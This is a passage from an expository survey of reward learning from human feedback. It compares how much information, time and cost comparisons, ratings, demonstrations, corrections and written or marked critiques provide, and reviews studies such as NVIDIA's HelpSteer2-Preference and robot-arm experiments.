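Bits measure how much uncertainty an answer removes, while a geometric picture shows which rewards the answer rules out. For the robot arm carrying coffee, the reward is a weighted sum of how direct its path is and how close the cup stays to the table. Suppose the arm has three possible paths.

| Path | Directness | Closeness to the table |
|---|---|---|
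| High | 10 | 2 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 |
| Low | 5 | 7 |

The two weights are w₁ and w₂. Doubling both would not change which path is best, so only their proportions and signs matter. We can therefore treat each possible reward as a direction, given by an angle between 0 and 360 degrees.

Someone who prefers the middle path to the high one indicates that 8w₁ + 6w₂ is at least 10w₁ + 2w₂, so w₂ is at least half of w₁. The boundary of this region is a straight line through the centre of the compass, and the answer rules out the half of the directions on one side of it. If all directions were equally likely beforehand, the answer revealed 1 bit.

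Suppose the person demonstrates the middle path when all three were available. The middle path must be at least as good as both the high one and the low one. The comparison with the low path requires w₂ to be at most three times w₁, which adds a second line. The two lines leave a wedge of 45 degrees, an eighth of the full circle, so this demonstration revealed 3 bits. That exceeds the ceiling of 1.6 bits for three options only because the middle path was the least likely answer. The average over the three possible demonstrations is 1.4 bits.

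With three or more features, the lines become planes. A comparison still cuts the space of rewards with one plane, while a demonstration cuts it with one for every alternative the person could have shown, though many of those cuts are redundant. A slider can reveal even more in theory. Bıyık shows that an exact answer between the slider's two ends restricts the weights to the plane itself, whereas a comparison restricts them only to one side of it. The amounts that Whitfill and Slocum's labellers gave would also restrict the weights to a plane if they were exact.

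The demonstration of the middle path doesn't show whether the person prefers the high path or the low one. More demonstrations in the same room won't help, since the person will show the middle path every time. Asking the person to compare the high and low paths would show which they prefer and cut the 45-degree wedge to either 18 or 27 degrees.

### Few answers or unlimited answers

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for four kinds of feedback, using a small grid world with two features and a simulated teacher who never makes mistakes. For each kind, they drew between 1 and 20 random answers and measured the share of possible rewards that still fitted them, repeating this 100 times for each number of answers. They also worked out which rewards would remain after unlimited feedback of one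 kind.

| Feedback | Rank with five answers (1 = fewest rewards left) | From 1 to 20 answers | Rank with unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 | Narrow after one answer, then little change | 3 |
| Comparisons | 2 | Steady narrowing, close to demonstrations from about 15 | 1 |
| Corrections | 3 | Slow narrowing that levels off | 2 |
| Stops | 4 | Slow narrowing that levels off, with the most rewards left | 4 |

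The order changes because a comparison can involve any two paths, while each of the other three kinds works like a restricted comparison. A demonstration ranks the best path above others from the same starting point, but doesn't rank those others against each other. A correction compares two paths from the same starting point. A stop compares halting with carrying on along one path, so it reveals nothing about features that aren't on that path.

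Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave fewer possible rewards than unlimited feedback of any other kind. Comparisons can't leave more, almost by definition, because someone who has answered every possible comparison has also answered the ones implied by every demonstration, correction and stop. They leave strictly fewer only if at least one comparison has an answer that the other feedback doesn't imply, like the choice between the high and low coffee paths, and the proof assumes that there is one.

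The result that comparisons overtake demonstrations applies in the limit, as the number of answers grows. In the experiment, demonstrations stayed ahead at every number of answers up to 20, although comparisons had nearly caught up by then. With language models, people could compare only a small fraction of the possible pairs of responses.

Both the experiment and the proof assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the rewards that fit an answer lie on one side of a plane. This no longer holds when a neural network estimates the reward from raw text.

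They also assume a perfectly rational teacher, so one mistaken answer permanently rules out the true reward. With an ordinary value of β, a mistake only makes the true reward less likely, and later answers can correct it. A careless demonstration does more damage than a careless comparison because it imposes several wrong constraints at once. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, in which demonstrations lost their advantage over comparisons when people were erratic.

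### The right room and the right decision

Even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to learn the reward. A robot that has only worked in rooms without rugs can't learn how much its owner values a rug, however many questions it asks there. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also present a method that first picks the environments that reveal the most about the reward, then the most useful feedback within them.

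In grid worlds not used for teaching, rewards learned with this method led to perfect behaviour for every kind of feedback, while rewards learned from the same number of randomly chosen answers did not. The method needed about five environments on average with demonstrations, seven with comparisons or corrections, and nine with stops. But it assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward, so the results show how good teaching could be, and ordinary people would find them hard to match.

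Random choice put comparisons at a particular disadvantage. In a world containing lava, randomly chosen stops worked better than randomly chosen comparisons, even though stops are the weakest kind of feedback in theory. The teacher tended to stop the robot just before it entered the lava, which mattered most. Two random paths rarely differ in how much lava they cross, so comparing them usually reveals little about whether to avoid it.

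A robot can also sometimes behave well without knowing the reward exactly. In an earlier paper, *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues gave a simulated robot up to 15 demonstrations or up to 40 answers of another kind, such as comparisons or corrections. After four demonstrations, the robot behaved almost as well as it could have with the true reward. With comparisons, its behaviour improved at first but levelled off before reaching that standard. Corrections led to good behaviour sooner than comparisons did, even though comparisons removed more uncertainty about the reward.

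In the coffee example, once the robot knows that the middle path is best, learning whether the person prefers the high path or the low one adds information but doesn't change what the robot should do. That preference would matter only in a room where something blocked the middle path. Larian and colleagues found that a robot can generally judge better whether it has had enough feedback by estimating how much reward it might still be losing than by measuring its remaining uncertainty.

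### Choosing what to ask

A system that chooses its own questions can get much more from each comparison. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, have a robot pick the question with the most expected information, which they write as a difference:

information = uncertainty about which answer the person will give − average uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known

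The second term measures how hard the question is for the person. For routes 1 and 3 in the laundry example, the answer gives 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. For routes 2 and 4, both terms are 0.84, so the robot would learn nothing from the answer. The best questions are easy for the person to answer, but the robot can't easily predict what the answer will be.

An earlier method, volume removal, looked for questions whose answers were equally likely under the robot's current estimate of the person's preferences. Bıyık and colleagues prove that asking someone to compare a trajectory with itself is an ideal question by this standard. In their less extreme example, a self-driving car has narrowed its passenger's preferred merging speed only to somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would halve that range if the passenger could tell the two speeds apart, which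 no passenger could do.

The researchers tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method. Participants found the questions chosen for the information they would provide significantly easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Bıyık and colleagues also measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. In simulations that used the older method of choosing questions, a robot given one demonstration and 10 comparisons learned as much as a robot given only comparisons, which needed 30 in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with an arm. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. Two more demonstrations helped in the lunar landing task and early in the driving task, but slowed learning with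 the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

They prove that a robot that will receive both kinds of feedback should get the demonstrations first. A demonstration that the person gives unprompted contains the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions after seeing one. The theorem concerns the order of the feedback, not which kind to collect more of, so it doesn't conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding about erratic people.

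*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol et al., 2022) lets the robot choose the kind of question as well. Before each query, the robot finds the best comparison, the best trajectory to have corrected, and the best trajectory to have approved or rejected. It then picks whichever of these, or a new demonstration, should give the most information.

In simulations with a perfect teacher, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then for comparisons. In one task where it couldn't request demonstrations, it asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 queries, then switched to comparisons. On average, it learned better than robots that used only one kind of feedback and a robot that always asked for three demonstrations and then comparisons. The advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same position, because repeated demonstrations from there look much alike.

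When Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned each kind of feedback a cost (20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no verdict), the preferred kind changed and the robot asked for many more verdicts. The researchers chose these costs as an example and did not measure them. Their formula also divides the information by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration counts as only 1.9 times as costly as a verdict, rather than four times. With the plain costs, the robot would have favoured verdicts even more.

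Any method that weighs information against effort needs a way to convert between the two. Bıyık and colleagues subtract the effort a question takes from the information it gives, and stop asking when the result is negative for every remaining question, so somebody must decide how many seconds of a person's time a bit is worth. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) describes a robot that chooses between asking for a preference and a demonstration, and it also needs a scale factor to make effort comparable with information. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues, 2025) also takes into account the chance that a person will answer at all, since a long request reveals nothing if people ignore it.

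### When comparing beats scoring

If a comparison carries at most 1 bit and a score can carry several, scoring might seem bound to win once a project collects enough answers. Shah and colleagues prove that this isn't so. Suppose people give n answers about d items, spread evenly, and we estimate the quality of each item as well as possible. In the worst case, the average squared error for scores is

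σ_s² × d / n

where σ_s is the typical size of the mistake in a score. For comparisons, the error lies between

0.0008κ × σ_c² × d / n and (5 / κ²) × σ_c² × d / n

where σ_c is the typical size of the mistake in judging a difference. The number κ depends on how widely the items vary relative to the mistakes, and it is never more than 1/4.

All the formulas contain d / n, so doubling the number of answers halves the error in either format, and collecting more answers favours neither scores nor comparisons. With enough answers to begin with, which format gives the smaller error depends on how large people's mistakes are in each and how widely the items vary.

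However, the theorem only loosely locates the balance, because its two limits for comparisons are far apart. Even with κ at its maximum of 1/4, the mistakes in scores must be about nine times as large as those in comparisons for the theorem to guarantee that comparing is better. For it to guarantee that scoring is better, the mistakes in comparisons must be about 70 times as large as those in scores. Most real projects probably fall between these limits. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the work, reaches the same conclusion about the number of items and answers, again with one threshold below which comparing is better and another above which scoring is better.

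More practically, Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known and measuring the mistakes. In their experiments, comparisons led to better estimates on the tasks where people rarely compared wrongly.

A project that already has scores should keep them. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2019) proves that scores allow better estimates than the order they imply, even if each rater distorts the scale arbitrarily. This is a reason to avoid the shortcut Lambert describes, in which developers turn ratings into pairs and discard the numbers. The result isn't an argument against asking people for direct comparisons, because people make different mistakes when comparing than when scoring.

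### Seconds per answer

Shah and colleagues also timed the participants in their seven tasks. For the five tasks with a right answer, the last column of the table below gives the error rates from the previous section converted into bits.

| Task | Median time when comparing | Median time when scoring | Most each comparison can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 98 s | 181 s | 0.67 bits |
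| Ages from photographs | 31 s | 70 s | 0.44 |
| Distances between cities | 84 s | 305 s | 0.34 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 66 s | 134 s | 0.28 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 144 s | 525 s | 0.03 |
| Relevance of search results | 105 s | 185 s | – |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 251 s | 342 s | – |

Comparing was faster on every task, but not always more efficient. On the spelling task, it cut the time by 73%, apparently because people stopped counting. They were then wrong 40% of the time, so their answers revealed almost nothing.

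The smallest saving, 27%, was on the taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's response. Comparing also takes fewer answers than rating when the items come in pairs. If each of the ten taglines appeared in only one pair, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a rating about 34. The pattern was similar for Zhao and colleagues' painting experts, who averaged about 34 seconds to rate one painting on five dimensions and 42 seconds to compare two, calculated from their total hours and number of judgments.

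A comparison takes longer than a rating here because there is more to look at. With long texts, reading takes up nearly all the time. Suppose an editor reads 240 words a minute, writes 20 words a minute, and needs 5 seconds to choose between two drafts and another 5 to say how much better the winner is. Leaving aside the time to read the newspaper report, the work takes this long:

| What the editor does | Drafts of 20 words | Drafts of 600 words |
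|---|---|---|
| Reads two drafts and picks one | 15 s | 305 s |
| Also says how much better it is | 20 s | 310 s |
| Picks one and writes a 20-word critique | 75 s | 365 s |
| Writes a new draft instead | 60 s | 1,800 s |

Asking for preference strength makes the short task a third longer and the long task less than 2% longer. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported an increase between these two, with stating an amount adding 6–10% to each judgment. A critique makes the short task five times as long but adds only a fifth to the long one. Once someone has spent five minutes reading, it is wasteful to collect only a single choice.

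Demonstrations don't benefit in the same way, because longer texts also take longer to write. With 600-word drafts, writing one takes about six times as long as comparing two. This favours methods like the one used by Scheurer and colleagues, in which a person writes a short critique and a model writes the long revision.

Ranking several items gets more judgments out of each item a person reads. In *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies*, Lee, Goel and colleagues (2014) timed people as they ranked proposals for reforming Finland's law on off-road traffic. Compared with choosing between two proposals, ranking three took 33% less time per bit, ranking four took 48% less and ranking six took 63% less. A ranking of six gives at most 9.5 bits, so it took only about three and a half times as long as one comparison, for three times as many proposals. These bit counts are maximums that treat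 every place in the ranking as a careful judgment, and people may well take less care over the middle places than over the top and bottom.

### Information per minute

The ceilings and reading speed above give a rough comparison if we allow 5 seconds to choose a score and 15 to put four drafts in order.

| Feedback | Most bits per minute, drafts of 20 words | Most bits per minute, drafts of 600 words |
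|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| Ranking of four | 7.9 | 0.45 |
| Rating out of 5 | 13.9 | 0.90 |

Ratings provide the most information per minute because the rater reads one draft rather than two. Mistakes reduce this lead but don't eliminate it. With 600-word drafts, a rater who is right half the time provides 0.12 bits per minute, while a labeller who picks the better of two drafts 79% of the time provides 0.05. If scores also vary with each rater's leniency, the lead could easily disappear.

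Bits from ratings and bits from comparisons also serve slightly different purposes. To learn from ratings which of two responses to reinforce, a system needs a rating of each. An editor takes 310 seconds to rate two long drafts and 305 to compare them. These times are so close that a project with long texts could ask for both the scores and a choice, then decide which to train on.

The table has no useful upper limit for how much a demonstration can reveal, but we can work out when one saves time over comparisons. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. If a person needs 4 seconds to compare two clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the demonstration saves time only if it takes less than 40 to 100 seconds, which is not long for steering an unfamiliar robot arm.

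Comparisons reveal less per minute if the person has to wait for each question. In a study where Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train a real robot arm, computing each question took about 45 seconds. At that rate, 10 comparisons would take about 8 minutes and 25 would take about 20, so even a slow demonstration would be worth giving. Participants preferred a mix of one demonstration and 15 comparisons to giving five demonstrations, but they didn't find the mix significantly easier, and several complained about the wait. A well-chosen question can therefore reveal less per minute than a random one if choosing it takes too long. A system can avoid this by preparing its questions in advance or in batches.

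These exchange rates come from robots with a handful of known features, so they may not hold for text. CH-Wang and co-authors' time logs, described in the section on which feedback trains the better model, are more relevant to text.

### Dollars per answer and AI raters

Human annotation for Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Christiano and colleagues estimated a cost of less than a cent each for short video clips. Skywork's annotation cost more because its annotators checked carefully.

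At those prices, having people label all 26 million pairs used to train the Skywork models would have cost between $2.6 million and $18.2 million. Even at 10 seconds a pair, it would have taken more than 72,000 hours. AI raters made a dataset of this size practical, and human labels helped to direct their work. In each of eight rounds, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled. For each of these pairs, they then retrieved similar unlabelled ones for AI models to judge:

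- If the reward model picked the wrong winner, they retrieved 8 similar pairs.
- If it picked the right winner with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

A correct choice at 55% confidence therefore led to four new pairs, while a correct choice at 95% confidence led to only one pair. This resembles how the robots chose questions, except that it targets the reward model's known weaknesses instead of calculating expected information. These rounds produced about a million pairs. In the automatic last stage, the researchers saved more work by keeping existing labels without rechecking them when the reward model agreed with enough confidence.

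A cheap label may carry little information. An AI rater that agrees with careful human judgment 79% of the time provides at most about a quarter of a bit per pair about what people want, the same as a human labeller with that accuracy. If three people are each right 79% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 89% of the time. But three answers from one model may repeat the same mistake, in which case the second and third add nothing. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by combining repeated answers from each model and then merging the results from several models, which helps to the extent that the models have different biases.

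The argument from reading time is also weaker for AI raters. A person who has spent five minutes reading can add a score with little extra effort, but a language model reads quickly and spends most of its time writing. A long critique from a model can therefore cost several times as much as a bare verdict, though both may cost far less than a person's time.

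## Which kind of feedback trains the better model?

Even cheap, informative feedback can train a poor model if the training method wastes the information. Experiments that train models on different kinds of feedback and compare the results have so far given mixed evidence. Ratings led to slightly better translations than comparisons in Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment, while comparisons worked better than exact scores on Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks but not on their Atari games. Whitfill and Slocum's chatbot improved a little when labellers also said what each better answer was worth. Four other tests compared plain choices with richer feedback.

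### Ratings against preferences at NVIDIA

Most datasets contain either ratings or preferences, so comparing a model trained on ratings with one trained on preferences usually means comparing different prompts and responses as well. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both kinds of feedback on the same prompts and responses.

NVIDIA's annotators saw a prompt with two responses. They rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they said which response was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't declare a tie. Three to five people judged each pair.

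The annotators agreed only moderately on the preferences at first, with a weighted κ, which counts large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised κ to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. For the helpfulness ratings, with outliers also removed, κ was 0.791. That last filter for preferences has no equivalent for ratings, so the fairer comparison is 0.843 against 0.791, though even that gap may come from the filtering.

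The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the gap between the two helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can distinguish responses that get the same score on a five-point scale.

Chance could account for some of these preferences. If three people see no difference and each picks a side at random, all three agree a quarter of the time. If five people do this, at least three always agree, and the researchers kept the three most similar answers.

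The filtered data contained 6,766 training pairs. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 questions, each with a known better response.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings on all five scales | 92.4 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
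| Preferences, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength multiplying the loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with strength multiplying the loss | 93.7 |
| The same, with a final adjustment | 94.1 |

Ratings and preferences worked almost equally well once training made good use of preference strength. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in the feedback.

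Subtracting a margin didn't help, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose annotators call one response much better than another, and the reward model correctly scores it 1 point higher. The margin method gives a loss of 2.13, the same as the plain formula gives when the model scores the wrong response 2 points higher. Training may then push the model away from a correct answer. Multiplying the plain loss by 3 instead gives only 0.94, and the largest losses occur when the model prefers the wrong response.

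Ratings and preferences worked best together, apparently because they contain different information. When the researchers replaced the preferences in the second stage with pairs made from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than with ratings alone. This is another reason to ask people for comparisons directly instead of deriving them from ratings.

The order mattered too. Training on preferences first and ratings second gave only 92.2. The preference-trained model's rewards ran from about −35 to 5, while the ratings ran from 0 to 4, so the second stage began with very large errors. Because preference training sets no zero point, a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one of its pair as the worse one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the model trained on ratings for selecting good training examples by a fixed standard.

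### How much the NVIDIA scores can bear

The differences in the table are small. With 2,985 questions, chance alone can move a score of 93 by nearly a point either way. For each method, the researchers also tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. The final adjustment moved the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them, and the researchers tried nearly thirty values for how far to move them. Combining both kinds of feedback may plausibly help, but the difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to show that it does.

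A more basic problem is that the annotators rated each response with the other one in view. A rating given that way is partly a comparison, and Bansal and colleagues found that people rate responses differently when they see two together. The annotators also chose a winner just after scoring both, so they may have chosen to match their scores. The test therefore compares two records of much the same judgment, and a company can't use it to decide whether to show its labellers one response or two.

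Preference strength also made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues skipped the reward model and trained chatbots on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. On Arena-Hard, the chatbots scored 52.8 without strength and 52.9 with it, both slightly below the original model's 55.7. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward model raised the score to 85.0.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, call RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, which by then scored above 95%. The benchmark also has quirks that reveal the right answer. In its mathematics questions, for example, the correct solution puts the answer in a box and the wrong one puts it after a heading, so a model can pick the winner by layout. For their new dataset of more than 40,000 pairs, the NVIDIA team asked annotators which response they preferred, how strongly, and why,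 in one or two sentences.

### Learning from written justifications

Wang and colleagues used the annotators' justifications to test whether reasons help. They trained language models to read both responses and say in words which was better. A model trained to write a human justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model trained to give only the verdict.

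Using up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the score from 86.1 to 88.1, but every model that answered in words did worse than the models that gave each response a number. Wang and colleagues suspect that choosing between two responses in one step is harder than scoring them separately, and that a model can learn why a response is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. They caution that the dataset was small and that annotators wrote their justifications with little guidance.

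The problem may lie more with the training method than with the justifications. These averaged about 100 words, so when a model learns to reproduce them, most of its training goes to people's phrasing and very little to the verdict. Li and colleagues also found that imitating human critiques worked much worse than using them to check a model's own reasoning.

NVIDIA's later work supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes its own critique before giving a score. Trained on the 2024 preferences, it scored 81.7 on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, while a Bradley–Terry model scored 77.3. On JudgeBench, another test of picking the correct response, they scored 72.0 and 68.6, respectively.

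The two models had different starting points, though. The critique method failed with the 70-billion-parameter model behind the Bradley–Terry scores, so the researchers switched to one that already reasoned before answering. Writing a critique also takes more than 100 times as much computing per judgment, a serious drawback when training needs so many judgments. And because the model wrote the critiques itself, the result is better evidence for having a model write critiques than for paying people to write them.

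### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, seven with robots and three with cars. A program with access to the true reward generated all the feedback.

| Feedback | What the computer provided |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip of up to 50 steps |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher true reward out of two |
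| Demonstration | A clip of a well-trained system, which counts as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | A well-trained system's attempt from the same starting point, which counts as better than the original clip |
| Description | The average true reward for a group of similar moments |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups has the higher average reward |

For each environment, the researchers generated about 10,000 answers of each kind, trained a reward model on each set, and used each reward model to train a new system. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In three environments, systems trained with some kinds of feedback performed as well as the well-trained systems. In others, such as the swimming task and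 one with a four-legged robot, the results were much worse than with the true reward.

The success of descriptions is less surprising given that a computer produced them, attaching an accurate number to each of 10,000 groups of similar positions and movements. This comes close to giving the reward model the true reward in pieces. A rating gives it only one score for 50 steps, and it has to work out which steps earned that score. A person describing good behaviour might say that the robot shouldn't lean too far forward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people.

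Metz and colleagues also added errors to the answers. The errors harmed training from descriptions least. A moderate number of errors sometimes even improved the trained behaviour, especially with corrections, perhaps because the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between clips. But the errors were of comparable size for every kind of feedback. Defenders of comparisons claim that people make smaller errors when they compare than when they rate, and the experiment doesn't test this, their main argument.

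Comparisons did have an advantage with smaller datasets, where their results held up relatively well while those from ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The researchers treat this as only a first indication, because they used the full dataset to set the rating bands and group the moments, and a small project wouldn't have that much data.

Metz and colleagues found only a weak link between how closely a reward model matches the true reward and how well the system trained on it performs. With the four-legged robot, the learned rewards matched the true reward well, but the trained systems still performed badly. With a humanoid robot, the match was poorer, particularly for demonstrations, yet the systems came close to expert performance.

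Both results make sense given what a reward model has to do. To train a robot to walk, it may only need to score walking above flailing, even if its scores are otherwise wrong. The researchers also measured the match on recorded clips, but a system in training can reach situations the clips don't cover, and a good match on the clips doesn't guarantee a good match there.

Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single kind of feedback for one running robot, but did no better than the average kind for a two-legged walker. Baur and colleagues, an overlapping team, later found no kind that was best overall either. In a lunar landing task, where a score of 100 matches training on the true reward, 32 demonstrations led to a score of 116, while 256 ratings led to 57 and 256 comparisons to 48. In a grid world with a trap, 64 comparisons did best with 78, followed by 64 ratings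 with 60 and a single demonstration with 47.

These answers were also simulated, and real people don't always prefer the behaviour with the higher true reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robot behaviour and could see each clip's total reward. In some comparisons, most of them still picked the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy.

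### Marking passages in a text

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) tested a kind of critique that takes hardly any writing. Annotators read two long answers to a difficult question about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, such as "it's too wordy", and chose the answer they preferred. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones.

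The language model that had written the answer then fixed the disliked passages one at a time. For example, an editor reading draft A of the bridge summary might mark "eighteen months" as wrong and the second sentence as incomplete. The model would first correct the length of the closure, then add the ferry to the second sentence. In the two resulting training pairs, the corrected draft is preferred to the original, and the draft with the ferry added is preferred to the corrected draft.

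Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers for the full task and 419 seconds for a plain choice. The difference was only 9% because reading took up most of the time in both cases.

The researchers trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on different kinds of pairs. Four people and an AI judge compared the models' answers, and the researchers turned the verdicts into Elo scores.

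| What the model learned from | Elo score from people | Elo score from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the finished revisions | 1377 | 1353 |
| Plain choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Pairs with only the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 | 1435 |
| Pairs of an original and its finished revision | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single steps of revision, 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
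| Single steps of revision, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

A 169-point Elo lead means that people would prefer the best model's answer to that of the model trained on plain choices about 73% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on 263 human comparisons across seven models. The 95% interval for the lead is 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates of 51% to 81%. The AI judge made many more comparisons and found a clearer gap.

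Marked passages produce several training pairs per answer, but the quality of the pairs seems to matter more than their number. With the number of pairs held at 277, single steps still scored 1620. Two answers that a model writes independently usually each have some advantages, and annotators agreed only moderately on which was better (κ = 0.47). A revision that fixes one fault makes a clearer pair, as with human edits.

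CH-Wang and colleagues didn't have anyone check that each step was an improvement, and they acknowledge that a half-revised answer may be inconsistent and worse than the original. They also didn't test a model that criticised and revised its own answers without any marks from people, so some of the gain could come from revision itself. That control matters because Wang and colleagues' editing model sometimes did better without critiques.

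The study is also very small. It used 277 annotated answers, while Stiennon and colleagues used about 64,000 choices to train a reward model for a single task. A few hundred plain choices may be too few to teach a model much. CH-Wang and colleagues don't know whether their method would improve today's leading models, which are far more capable than the one they trained.

### Telling a robot what to change

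People can also comment briefly on what a robot did, for example by saying "move farther from the stove". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared such comments with choices between two robot trajectories. The paper calls the comments comparative because people use them to ask for more or less of something.

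The robot first has to learn what the remarks mean. The researchers paired up recorded trajectories and attached a phrase to each pair that described how the second differed from the first. A neural network turned every trajectory into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for every phrase. Training adjusted both until the list for a phrase pointed in the same direction as the difference between the two trajectories. After that, the robot can add a remark to a trajectory:

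improved trajectory = shown trajectory + remark

Suppose the first number stands for speed and the second for distance from the stove. If the trajectory shown is (0.5, −0.4) and "move farther from the stove" is (0, 1), adding them gives the improved trajectory (0.5, 0.6), which has the same speed but is farther from the stove. The real lists are longer, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings.

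The robot doesn't need to carry out the improved trajectory. It records that the person prefers the improved trajectory to the one shown, and uses that preference to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. It also treats the remark as a choice, much as Jeon and colleagues proposed. Somebody who asks for more distance could have asked for more speed, so the robot infers that distance would bring the larger improvement. In simulations, using both inferences worked better than using either alone.

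In those simulations, the robot also learned faster from remarks than from comparisons. With comparisons, it kept getting better at predicting which of two trajectories the simulated person would prefer, but the trajectory it ranked highest got worse. Metz and colleagues found the same mismatch between the accuracy of a reward model and the quality of the resulting behaviour.

Ten people then tried both methods with a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon off a hook without hitting a pan on the stove below. Each person gave 20 remarks in one session and 20 comparisons in the other, and half of them gave the remarks first. After every five answers, they rated the trajectory that the robot ranked highest.

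| | Remarks | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People who found the method time-efficient | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| People who found the robot adaptable | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| People who found the method convenient | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Over the whole session, people rated the robot's choices significantly higher when it learned from remarks than when it learned from comparisons (p < 0.05). Remarks also took 11.3% less time on average, even though people had to type them. This was because people watched one trajectory instead of two and didn't have to choose between trajectories that were almost equally good. More people found comparisons convenient, presumably because pressing a key is easier than thinking of something to say.

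The comparisons could have been better chosen, since the robot picked the trajectories at random. Bıyık, who also worked on this study, had shown with other colleagues that people find well-chosen comparisons easier to answer. A fair test would use the best available questions for both methods. Hirota and colleagues developed a way to choose which trajectory to show for a remark, but in a separate study with ten people it did not perform significantly better than random choice.

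The participants had also just finished another experiment in which they improved the robot's trajectories with remarks, so they had more practice with that method. The time per answer leaves out the preparation, in which the researchers collected 321 trajectories and 496 phrases about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The robot couldn't use a remark about something else, such as noise.

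### Why the results differ

In each test, some richer kind of feedback did at least as well as a plain choice, but its advantage varied widely. NVIDIA found a gain of about one point on a benchmark, while CH-Wang and colleagues found a win rate of roughly 73%.

One likely reason is the amount of data. NVIDIA had thousands of pairs, CH-Wang and colleagues had 277, and each robot user gave 20 answers. A single choice doesn't show why the person made it, so an explanation is most valuable when there are few other choices. With enough choices, a reward model can infer many of the reasons from the pattern. Larian and colleagues proved that, in the extreme case, unlimited comparisons reveal more about the reward than unlimited demonstrations or corrections. Nobody has tested whether marked passages would still outperform tens of thousands of plain choices.

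Metz and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since comparisons held up best when answers were scarce. But the feedback that did worse there was numerical, unlike the reasons that worked well in the two small human studies.

The methods also used those reasons differently in training. NVIDIA's 2024 models learned to reproduce people's justifications, which made them perform worse. CH-Wang and colleagues used the reasons to produce a better answer, and Hirota and colleagues used them to work out a better trajectory. Both then trained on pairs in which the improved version ranked above the original. These two methods gained the most from people's reasons and still learned from comparisons, but a person's remark rather than chance determined how the two outputs differed.

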